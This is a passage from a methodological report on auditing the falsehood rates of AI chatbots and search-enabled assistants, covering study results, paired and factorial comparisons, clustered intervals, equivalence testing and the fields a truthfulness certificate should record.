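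Developers also publish results from closed-book tests, in which the model can't look anything up. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model declined fewer closed-book factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. With search, a model may find answers to many questions it would otherwise have declined, so a closed-book result can't replace an audit of a service that searches.

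### Real sources and accurate reports of them

A model can cite a real paper and still misreport what is in it. Fan and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately on the research questions:

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
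| GPT-5.2 thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search nearly eliminated invented references, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond their sources. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model might have only a title and a short extract to work from. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which cited more encyclopedic pages, and this probably explains part of the gap between them.

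Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that only 3.3% of errors on news questions came from misreading. A news question asked for one detail and offered five options, whereas a research answer contained many claims that the model had to phrase itself. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day test, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. Content failures are also harder to grade. In a check of about 120 claims by Fan and colleagues, the grader's verdicts matched those of human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed and 87.9% of the time on its content.

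Both columns in the table count a true claim with a bad citation as an error, so neither is a falsehood rate. Conversely, a grader who checks only the citation will pass a false claim, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, if the cited page contains the same mistake. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. An auditor therefore needs independent evidence to tell whether a claim is true.

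### When search adds falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes a sharp rise in repeated falsehoods to the arrival of live search. Chatbots that had declined to discuss recent news began to answer, sometimes from unreliable sites. Its figures, together with the combined failure rates in a press release from NewsGuard (2025), give the following results:

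| Per 100 prompts | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the false claim | 51 | 65 |
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
| Declined to answer | 31 | 0 |
| False per attempted answer | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots gave 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Answering more often can't be the whole explanation, because a larger share of the attempted answers was also false (last row). But NewsGuard didn't test the same models with search switched on and off, and both the models and the news changed over the year, so the figures can't show how much of the rise search caused. NewsGuard sells data to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

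NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. That audit used only ten false claims, so the apparent improvement since August could easily come from the choice of claims.

NPR and NewsGuard got better results in a joint test in July 2026. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with internet access corrected the story about three quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries corrected most of the stories, but those in Microsoft's Bing usually didn't. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded, which fits the idea that bad pages cause errors. Another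 possible explanation is that stories with few reliable sources are harder to check.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied a wider range of news questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters, working in 14 languages, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy errors in 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The figure for major accuracy errors is the closest to a falsehood rate. The study shows that assistants make frequent errors about news, but it can't show whether they would make fewer without search.

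Search also gives limited protection against false premises. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of their news questions and added "insufficient information" as an option. The accuracy of four models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5, which did worst, accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The researchers suggest that models search for evidence that fits the user's version of events. The altered questions were deliberately misleading, so the drop would be smaller in an audit of prompts from ordinary use.

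Search raised accuracy on unaltered questions about US and Canadian news from 51–61% to 89–97%. Controlled comparisons like this one, and Fan and colleagues', mostly favour search. The evidence that search adds falsehoods comes from weaker comparisons, but the risk is real enough to justify testing subjects separately when they have more false pages than reliable ones.

### Errors that share a page or a day

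If ten users ask about the same medicine and the search engine ranks one faulty page first, all ten may get the same false answer. Different models can also make similar errors in this way. Suzgun and colleagues found that models from all four AI companies they tested made similar wrong substitutions in Hindi.

Whether the auditor must group answers by page depends on what the certificate covers. If it covers only the day of the audit and the auditor drew the prompts independently, the answers are independent, as they were for the prompts about 50 drugs drawn from a log. If it covers the coming months, the auditor must group the answers, because whether a popular page contains a mistake in a given month is partly chance, and a mistake there can affect the answer to every prompt that leads to the page.

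Suppose an audit asks 1,000 prompts once each and finds 40 false answers. Twenty of the 1,000 answers relied mainly on the same page, and 15 of those were false. Each of the other 980 relied on a different page. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2% for the falsehood rate. Clustering them by page widens the interval to 1.1% to 6.9%. The shared page accounts for 89% of the estimated variance, so even the wider interval is unreliable. It would help to report that the falsehood rate would be 2.5% if the model had answered those 15 prompts correctly.

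Answers often draw on several pages, so groups of answers that share a page overlap, and the auditor can't always tell which page caused an error. Recording every retrieved page at least lets the auditor find the ones that recur among false answers.

A search outage affects every prompt run that day. Suppose an auditor spreads 1,000 different prompts evenly over ten days and finds four false answers on each of nine days, but 14 on the day search was down. The overall rate is 5%. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% interval of 3.6% to 6.4%. Grouping them by day raises the standard error to 1.0 points and, with the t value for ten clusters, widens the interval to 2.7% to 7.3%. A correlation (ρ) of only about 0.01 between answers from the same day is enough to double the variance.

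If the auditor had run all 1,000 prompts on one day, the result would probably have been near 4% or near 14%, and the data would not have revealed the difference between days. With the same variation, the true standard error would be about 2.4 points for one day, 1.8 for two, 1.0 for ten and 0.9 for 20. Spreading an audit over more days therefore makes it more precise without requiring extra answers.

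Day effects aren't always this large. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, GPT-5's daily accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. With 150 independent questions a day and an average accuracy of 85%, chance alone would produce the same figure. The other frontier models also varied about as much as chance predicts. But rare outages are easy to miss in two weeks. Even if search worked on all 14 days, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of days it fails would be 19%.

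### A stored index or the live web

An auditor can't stop the live web from changing. They can either save a collection of pages and have the system search only those, or use the live service and repeat the audit over several days.

With a stored index, every run uses the same documents, so a second auditor can reproduce the retrieval, and any change in the results must come from something other than the documents. The auditor can also check that the reference answers agree with the facts as of the collection date. If the operator's product searches a fixed set of company documents, a stored index is clearly the better choice, because a copy of that set matches what users get.

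Auditing a product that searches the open web with a stored index instead can overstate its accuracy. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment, led by Matthew DeVerna, in which models predicted the ratings that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 political claims. Live search helped OpenAI's models moderately and Google's much less. When the researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a good argument for building products on curated evidence, but supplying those summaries would be a poor way to audit a product that doesn't have them, because they came from the same organisation as the correct ratings.

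Auditors often have to use live search because they can't replace a commercial provider's search engine with their own index. Live runs include the faulty pages, ranking changes and outages that users encounter. The main disadvantage of live runs is that nobody can repeat them exactly. Suzgun and colleagues note that a provider can change its index, its ranking or the model itself without changing the model's name.

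Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing its fact-checks and again afterwards, to measure how their answers change. Every model that had taken a fake picture of a Ryanair window for a real one corrected itself after the fact-check appeared. Two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth as real. Grok stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was mayor. Full Fact did not compare these results with answers about claims it hadn't checked, so some of the corrections might have happened without the fact-checks.

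Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. The website was retested after Full Fact had contacted Google, so the results don't show what it would have answered earlier. But the objection is fair when an audit is for a certificate, because an app and a developer interface may use different search settings, and an auditor should test the version that users have.

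Companies can change how their systems handle the specific prompts an auditor discloses. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. A later audit with the same prompts would find fewer errors even if the system had improved on nothing else, so the auditor needs to keep some prompts secret or draw new ones.

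For a service that uses the live web, the best plan is usually to spread new prompts over at least ten days and repeat a small fixed set every day. The new prompts estimate the falsehood rate, while the fixed set shows whether the system is changing. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a benchmark in which leading models answered the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff manually graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions and found that models sometimes presented outdated information as current. A set of 22 questions can reveal changes but is too small to give a precise rate. The auditor also has to update the reference answers, because an answer that is correct in the first week may be false by the tenth.

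### Calculators, code and databases

Other tools remove some errors and leave others. A calculator multiplies correctly, but if the model enters ten times the right dose per kilogram, the answer will be precise and dangerously wrong. Running code exposes an invented function, because the program stops with an error message. In HalluHard's coding questions, invented function calls were more common than invented packages. But a program can run and still use the wrong formula. A database query may return nothing because a name was misspelt, and the model may then tell the user that no record exists.

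Tools can also fail silently, with the model answering as usual and no error message appearing. While collecting data for *Who Gets Named*, the researcher sent 600 web search requests to an OpenAI interface that did not support search for that model. The replies looked normal but came from training data alone. The researcher noticed the problem and collected all 600 again. An auditor who missed it would have reported the model's falsehood rate without search as its rate with search.

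Missing citations are an imperfect sign of this failure. After the correction, 137 of the 600 new replies still had no citations, but 136 of those were clarifying questions, such as which Dublin the user meant. Nor does a citation prove that a search took place, since models without search also cite sources from memory. The provider's log of tool calls is better evidence where the auditor can get it.

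The auditor can also include check questions that the system can answer only with the tool, such as questions about that morning's news. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Grok 4 got an average of 0.8 out of 25 US and Canadian questions wrong each day with search and 12.2 without it. A batch of 25 questions would reveal a complete failure of the tool at once, but it could easily miss a tool that fails on one request in 20. The auditor needs the log to detect failures that infrequent.

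If the auditor caused a search to fail, for example by using the wrong interface, the auditor should discard the affected answers and collect them again. If the operator's own search service failed, users would have received those answers too, so the audit should include them. Suppose a system gives false answers 2% of the time with search and 8% without it, and search silently fails on 10% of prompts. Users then get false answers 2.6% of the time, but an audit that discarded every failed search would report 2%.

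## Comparing configurations within one audit

An auditor can test whether a setting matters by running the same prompts with only that setting changed and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. This reveals smaller effects than comparing two overall rates, because a prompt that is hard under one configuration is usually hard under the other too.

### The paired comparison

Suppose an auditor puts 400 prompts to a system once under configuration A and once under configuration B. A gives 16 false answers, B gives 28, and 10 prompts fail under both:

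| | True under B | False under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True under A | 366 | 18 | 384 |
| False under A | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 372 | 28 | 400 |

The falsehood rates are 4% and 7%. For each prompt, the auditor scores a false answer 1 and a true one 0, then subtracts A's score from B's. The result is +1 for 18 prompts, −1 for 6 and 0 for the other 376. The mean difference is 12/400, or 3 points, and

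variance of the differences = (18 + 6)/400 − 0.03² = 0.0591

standard error = √(0.0591/400) = 1.22 points.

The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points, so B is probably worse than A.

An auditor who treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would miss this. The standard error would be √(0.04 × 0.96/400 + 0.07 × 0.93/400), or 1.61 points, and the interval would run from about −0.2 to 6.2. That formula leaves out the covariance between the two sets, although their errors have a correlation of 0.44. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 700 prompts per configuration for the same precision. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires no extra answers. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a slightly larger gain in 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15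 times as many questions in those comparisons.

McNemar's test gives a p-value for the same comparison, using only the 24 prompts whose verdict changed. If the setting made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur 2.3% of the time. This is the exact version of the test, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses when fewer than 25 verdicts change.

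Even with pairing, 400 prompts are rather few for an effect of this size. Kotawala's formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0591/0.03², or about 515 prompts, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Many comparisons use far fewer. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tested a basic retrieval system and four more elaborate ones on the same 50 questions. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.9% to 11.3%, but the data did not support any ranking of the four elaborate systems.

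The comparison is fair only if nothing else differs between the configurations. The auditor should run both on the same days, so that a search outage affects both, and grade them identically. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting final answers from the same replies to a mathematics test, and measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. The auditor also has to store the prompt number with every verdict, so that verdicts on the same prompt can be matched. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the outcomes for each condition but did not link them across conditions, which ruled out McNemar's test.

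If there are several answers per prompt, the auditor first averages them within each prompt and configuration, then takes the differences between the averages. With K answers per configuration, the variance of the mean difference is

(B_d + W_d/K)/N,

where B_d is the variance of the true differences between prompts and W_d is the random variation of the two configurations added together. Suppose W_d is 0.035 in the example, which leaves 0.0241 for B_d. Four answers per prompt would then reduce the margin of error from ±2.4 to ±1.8 points. Repeats help more here than in an audit of a single rate, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between prompts. For a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison with one answer each. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to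 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

### Several settings at once

Two changes can have a different effect together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose an operator is considering web search and an instruction to say "I don't know":

| Falsehood rate | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 8% | 5% |
| Search | 4% | 3% |

Search alone removes 4 points and the instruction alone removes 3, so if the effects were additive, the rate with both would be 1%. The actual rate is 3%, an interaction of 2 points, because the two changes prevent some of the same errors.

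Gains from retrieval techniques often overlap like this. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, found that three techniques that should together have improved document ranking by 47% improved it by only 17%. Gains in faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer, came closer to adding up. Separate tests predicted a 28% gain, and the best complete system achieved 32%. Pairwise interactions also explained less than 20% of the variance in faithfulness, the threshold the researchers had set in advance, so interactions aren't always large.

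Interactions between settings can also make a combination perform worse than their separate effects predict. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. GPT-4o mini scored 12.2 points below the prediction when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, as an expert and with moderate urgency. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern. The 12.2-point gap is the largest of 40 interaction terms, so chance has probably inflated it somewhat, especially as the formula counts the baseline twice. A baseline measured 2 points too low would make all eight of a model's interaction terms 4 points too negative. The study also tested coding, not factual questions. But it shows why an auditor can't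 assume that individually harmless settings will be harmless in combination.

A full factorial design, like the one Jadhav and colleagues used, tests every combination of settings, so five settings with two levels each require 32 configurations. A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset. For each setting, the auditor can code the operator's current choice as +1 and the alternative as −1, then run only the 16 configurations in which the five codes multiply to +1. To measure the effect of search, the auditor takes each prompt's average over the eight configurations with search, subtracts its average over the eight without, and analyses these differences as before. The other four effects are estimated the same way, so every answer contributes to all five estimates.

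These 16 configurations make some effects impossible to separate. The code for search always equals the product of the other four codes, so its effect is mixed with the interaction among those four settings. Each pairwise interaction is mixed with a three-way one. The design is therefore reliable only if interactions among three or more settings are small. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used it to study five changes to the training of small models, and estimated both single and pairwise effects. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) used it only to find important single settings and studied interactions in a follow-up experiment, which is the safer approach for an audit. In the first study, +1 meant that a change was switched on, so the 16 configurations did not include the one with every change off. Coding the current choices as +1 ensures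 that the audit includes the system users have.

With more settings, software can choose which combinations to test. Levy and colleagues had 30,720 possible combinations, and running them all would have cost about $600,000 in model fees. An algorithm selected 242 that would let them estimate all single and pairwise effects. Because they dropped one technique and some runs timed out, they ran only 167, too few to estimate every pairwise interaction. An auditor who cancels runs partway through should check which effects the remaining runs can still measure.

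### Correcting for many comparisons

Five configurations form ten pairs. If none of them differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.005. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5%.

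The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, so it usually detects more differences. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in language models, used it for the main analysis and Holm's method as a stricter check, under which fewer results remained significant. An auditor can reasonably use Benjamini–Hochberg to choose settings for further testing and Holm's method for differences that the final report will state as established.

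The p-value of 0.023 for A and B is significant if that was the only planned comparison, but not if it was the smallest of ten. The correction has to cover every comparison the auditor made. Chandrahas ranked nine models and corrected for all 36 pairs, even though the results highlighted only the eight pairs that were adjacent in the ranking. To lose less statistical power, the auditor can decide in advance to compare each alternative only with the current configuration, which reduces ten tests to four.

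These corrections protect against false alarms. In a truthfulness audit, a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary extra test, whereas a missed effect may leave users with a less truthful system than the certificate describes. If a difference is no longer significant after correction, the setting may still be harmful.

### Showing that a setting does not matter

The unpaired interval for A and B included zero, but it also included an increase of 6 points. With few enough prompts, almost any setting will appear to have no significant effect. To show that a setting doesn't matter, the auditor must fix a tolerance before the audit, and the whole interval for the difference must lie within it. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out an increase as large as the tolerance and one to rule out a decrease that large. Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to requiring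 the 90% interval to lie within the tolerance.

Suppose a configuration C also gives 16 false answers but disagrees with A on 24 prompts, 12 in each direction. The measured difference is zero, with a standard error of √(0.06/400), or 1.22 points. The 90% interval runs from −2.01 to 2.01, so C just fails to qualify as equivalent within ±2 points. For an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, the required number of prompts is

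n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d/m²,

where d is the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ and m is the tolerance. With a d of 6%, a tolerance of 2 points takes about 1,285 prompts and a tolerance of 1 point about 5,140. If the true difference isn't exactly zero, the auditor needs more. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, but this gives only about a 60% chance of success, because the measured difference can stray too far from zero in either direction.

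Singh examined 16 published claims that a model compressed to use less memory performs as well as the original. None included a numerical tolerance set in advance. Singh also found in public records 145 comparisons where two models had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the models got different questions right. An auditor should therefore report how many verdicts changed as well as the net difference. If the system samples its answers, some verdicts will change even between two runs of the same configuration, so the auditor needs repeated runs to know how many changes are normal.

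The right tolerance depends on the decision. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed 10 points. Four of its models showed significant differences between languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, so the results still counted as equivalent. Both tolerances would be too wide for a system with a falsehood rate of 4% and a limit of 5%, where an increase of just over 1 point would mean failure. If only increases matter, the auditor can ignore the lower end of the interval.

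### Chosen settings and sampled settings

Statisticians call a setting "fixed" if the experimenter chose its values deliberately and "random" if the values are a sample from a wider range. If an operator uses only two system prompts, the setting is fixed, and the auditor should report a result for each. If the certificate is meant to cover any harmless rewording of a system prompt, the tested wordings are a sample, and the interval must allow for the wordings the auditor didn't test.

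If the falsehood rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, averaging over four wordings instead of testing one cuts the part of the standard error due to wording from 0.6 to 0.3 points. The auditor also has to define the set of wordings being sampled, for example as every rewording that two reviewers judge equivalent. Otherwise it is unclear which wordings the result applies to.

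A few values of a setting are enough to compute an average score but not to measure how much scores vary with that setting. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated scores from three models and four prompt wordings. The estimated variance between wordings was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. Models are harder to add, so one option is to treat them as fixed and limit the claim to the models tested.

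### Total evaluation error

Messing combines these ideas in a framework called total evaluation error, which estimates how much each part of an evaluation contributes to the uncertainty of its result. It has four steps:

1. Decide what may vary. Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as random, and temperature and the choice of model as fixed.
2. Run a small pilot in which every item meets every combination of wording, temperature and grader, with some repeats.
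3. Fit a mixed model to the scores. It estimates a variance for each random part and for each pairwise interaction, such as graders disagreeing more on some items than on others.
4. Project the standard error of larger designs by dividing each variance by the number of values the design would average over, then choose the best design for the budget.

Leaving out temperature and the smaller interactions, the projection for N items, V wordings, M graders and R repeats is

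variance = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(grader)/M + σ²(item × grader)/(NM) + σ²(repeat)/(NVMR).

A naive standard error includes only the variation that shrinks as N grows. Suppose 2,000 independent answers give a standard error of 0.44 points, and graders differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 1 point. The full standard error with one grader is √(0.44² + 1²), or 1.09 points, and adding prompts cannot bring it below 1. Messing tested naive intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the naive 95% interval around a single configuration's result covered the average over all the tested graders and wordings only 78% of the time. With more data, the interval narrowed but stayed centered on the wrong value.

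In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected margins of error were about two to three times as wide as the naive ones.

The safety application used 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark made by MLCommons, which funded the work. Three model graders judged whether each response was safe. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and graders' tendency to disagree more on some responses than on others accounted for another 16.7%. Using three graders and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost.

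The grader will probably matter less in a truthfulness audit with clear reference answers than in a safety audit, because safety judgements leave more room for opinion. Messing's percentages also come from only three graders, and Kishore's example shows how uncertain a variance estimated from three values can be. The framework measures disagreement, so it can't detect a mistake that all the graders share. Its intervals also allow for graders outside the panel, which makes them wider than necessary if the result is meant to describe only what this panel would decide. In that case, they covered the target 99% to 100% of the time in Messing's simulations. A small pilot that varies the grader, the wording and the repeats is still a cheap way to find out which of them to spend the budget on. On MMLU, where there was no grader, the pilot results pointed to adding questions instead.

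### Three ways to report the result

Suppose 80% of users get configuration A, which has a falsehood rate of 4%, and 20% get configuration B, which has a rate of 7%. The auditor could report both rates, the average weighted by use (4.6%), or only the worst rate (7%).

Separate rates support the narrowest claim, that each tested configuration has about the stated rate. They are the most useful figures for a reader who knows which configuration applies, but a developer can exploit them by testing many configurations and publishing only the best result. If ten configurations all have a true rate of 5.5% and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point, the lowest measured rate will be about 4% on average. Messing reports that 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena before its launch and only the top score was published. With one grader and one wording,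 picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add an expected 56 Elo points, the unit of the site's rankings. Averaging over three graders and five wordings would reduce the gain to 32. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends testing the best-performing prompt again on new samples, which would also remove the advantage of a lucky first result.

The weighted average supports a claim about the answers users get overall. To calculate its interval, the auditor averages the two results for each prompt using the same weights, then treats the prompts as the sample. The resulting interval is 2.8% to 6.4%. Because A and B tend to fail together, using the same prompts for both makes this interval slightly wider, while it makes the interval for a difference narrower. The average doesn't show the higher risk for people who get B, and it depends on usage figures that usually come from the operator.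 If B's share were really 50%, the average would be 5.5%, above a limit of 5%. An operator could also move users to B after the audit without changing either configuration.

The worst rate supports a claim about every tested configuration, whatever the mix of users, but not about untested ones. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst performance of Llama 2 70B across prompts with the same meaning, and no reliable way to identify the worst prompt in advance. The easiest way to game the worst rate is to leave out configurations that might do badly. Even an honest operator has a reason to test fewer, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If ten configurations each had a true rate of 4% and a standard error of 1 point, the worst measured rate would be about 5.5% on average.

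To certify that all tested configurations are below the limit, the auditor can require each one's 95% upper bound to be below it, without correcting for the number of configurations. If one of them has a true rate above the limit, the system can pass only if that configuration's bound is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. But if the operator may choose which configuration to certify after seeing the results, the auditor does need a correction, because each additional configuration is another chance to pass by luck.

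## What configuration a certificate must specify

A certificate should describe the tested system precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the system now in use is the same one. For each setting, the auditor can fix an exact value, allow a range of tested values, or only record the value at the time of the audit.

### Fix, allow a range or record

Whether a certificate should fix a setting, allow a range or only record it depends on how much the setting affects the falsehood rate and who can control it. Operators control the system prompt, and a single line in it can change the rate by tens of percentage points, so a certificate should fix the exact text. Nobody can keep the live web constant, so the certificate can only record the dates of the searches. If the operator wants to vary a setting, the certificate can allow a range, provided the auditor has tested the values it covers.

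For an operator who builds a product on another company's model, the fields are:

| Field | How to identify it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Dated version name, or a checksum of the files if the model is downloadable | Fix |
| Numerical precision | Number format in the serving settings, or the provider's statement | Fix if the operator runs the model, otherwise record |
| Serving software and chips | Version number and chip type | Fix or test a range if the operator runs the model, otherwise record |
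| Decoding settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, length limit, stop sequences and seed policy in the request log | Fix |
| Reasoning effort | Level in the request log | Fix, or test every level users can choose |
| System prompt | Full text and a checksum | Fix, and list any tested rewordings |
| Tools | Names, versions, instructions and the log of calls | Fix the list and record the failure rate |
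| Search provider and index date | Provider, site filters, user location, date of any stored index | Fix the provider, filters and stored index; record the dates of live searches |
| Memory | Whether it is on and what it contained | Fix, or test both on and off |
| Output filters | Version and strictness | Fix if they belong to the operator, otherwise record |
| Routing between models | Model named in the log for each answer | Fix one model, or record each model's share |
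| Interface | App or API, account type, region | Fix |
| Audit dates | First and last day of testing | Record |
| Grader version | Snapshot, instructions and code version | Fix for the audit and all retests |

A certificate must name a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model. Many providers also offer a general name that they can point at newer versions, and a certificate for that name would cover models nobody had tested. The certificate can also include a checksum of the system prompt, which is a short code calculated from the prompt's text. The code changes if any of the text does, so an operator can later prove to an auditor that the prompt is still the certified one without publishing it.

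A certificate should sometimes fix a setting even when its measured effect is small. In several studies, moving the temperature between 0 and 1 barely changed error rates, but the operator sends the temperature with every request, so fixing it takes no extra work. Precision and serving software usually have little effect too, although one model's fabrication rate roughly doubled between servers with different software versions. An operator who rents a model can rarely see these settings, let alone fix them. The certificate should then list them as "not disclosed", which warns readers that the provider could change them without breaking the certificate's terms.

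Output filters are separate programs that block or rewrite an answer before the user sees it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document whether a model's safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. An audit for a certificate should use the same filter settings that users get. A filter that blocks doubtful medical answers lowers the falsehood rate and raises the abstention rate, and an auditor who tests the model without the filter would miss both effects.

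Routing can change the hallucination rate even if every model stays the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. A router might send 30% of questions to high-effort reasoning and answer the rest without reasoning. Cutting the high-effort share to 10%, perhaps to save money, would raise the hallucination rate from about 40% to 44%, based on GPT-5.2's results on legal questions.

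The grader isn't part of the product, but a stricter or more lenient one would change the measured rate even if the system stayed the same. The network's guide therefore recommends keeping the logs of both the grader and the tested model, and recording the exact version of the evaluation code. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds the grader's instructions to this list.

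*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, recommends recording the procedure separately for each scored task, because tasks within one benchmark can use different prompts, settings and denominators. It puts model identity, serving details and timestamps in the record of each run. The same split works for certificates. If an auditor reports one rate for medicine and another for tax, each rate needs its own description of the procedure, while the run records show which system the auditor actually reached on which day.

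### Kaur's template and the statistical fields

Kaur offers a template for reporting red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output, and particularly tests that find none. Many of its 22 fields suit a truthfulness audit unchanged, including the unit of a trial, the exact number of trials and of failures, the number of answers per prompt, ρ or an upper bound on it, the effective sample size, and an interval that allows for clustering. The template also asks for the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, which the evaluator must choose beforehand.

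Other fields in the certificate describe how well a test procedure separates dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur wants evaluators to run the procedure on a model known to have the harmful capability and report how often the procedure succeeds. The nearest equivalent in a truthfulness audit is to give the grader answers known to be false and report how many it marks as false.

Anthropic's figure for Claude 2, for example, omits the number of flagged responses for each prompt, which would have determined both the rate per response and the correlation ρ. Four of 328 prompts produced at least one response flagged as harmful in five attempts, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. If each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, ρ would be about 0, and if each produced five, it would be 1. Kaur writes that, according to Anthropic's model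 card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which rules out both extremes but isn't enough to calculate the rate or ρ.

Such omissions are common. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm. None of the nine documents gave the information about clustering needed to interpret the rate.

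The template has no fields for temperature, system prompt, serving software or abstentions. A certificate therefore needs Kaur's statistical fields, the configuration fields and the abstention rate. It should also state whether the interval describes the tested prompts or the wider population, since the two intervals that NIST distinguishes can differ widely.

The certificate should also state the source of the prompts. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmarks' prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. These benchmarks imitate attackers, so they differ somewhat from ordinary use by design. But without some link between the tested prompts and the ones users type, even a perfect score puts no upper limit on the failure rate users experience.

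### A model certificate

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on another company's model and wants to show that its falsehood rate is below 5%. The certificate could look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Pharmacy assistant in the mobile app, UK accounts |
| Result | 3.0% of answers false, 95% interval 2.0% to 4.0%; below the 5% limit |
| Population | Questions about medicines in English, drawn at random from the app's log for August 2026 |
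| Sample | 1,200 prompts, 4 answers each; 144 false answers of 4,800 |
| Abstentions | 6.0% of answers; 3.2% of attempted answers false |
| Clustering | ρ of 0.60 within prompts; effective sample size 1,714 |
| Interval method | Standard error clustered by day, 12 days, t distribution |
| Model | Snapshot of 10 June 2026; precision and serving software not disclosed |
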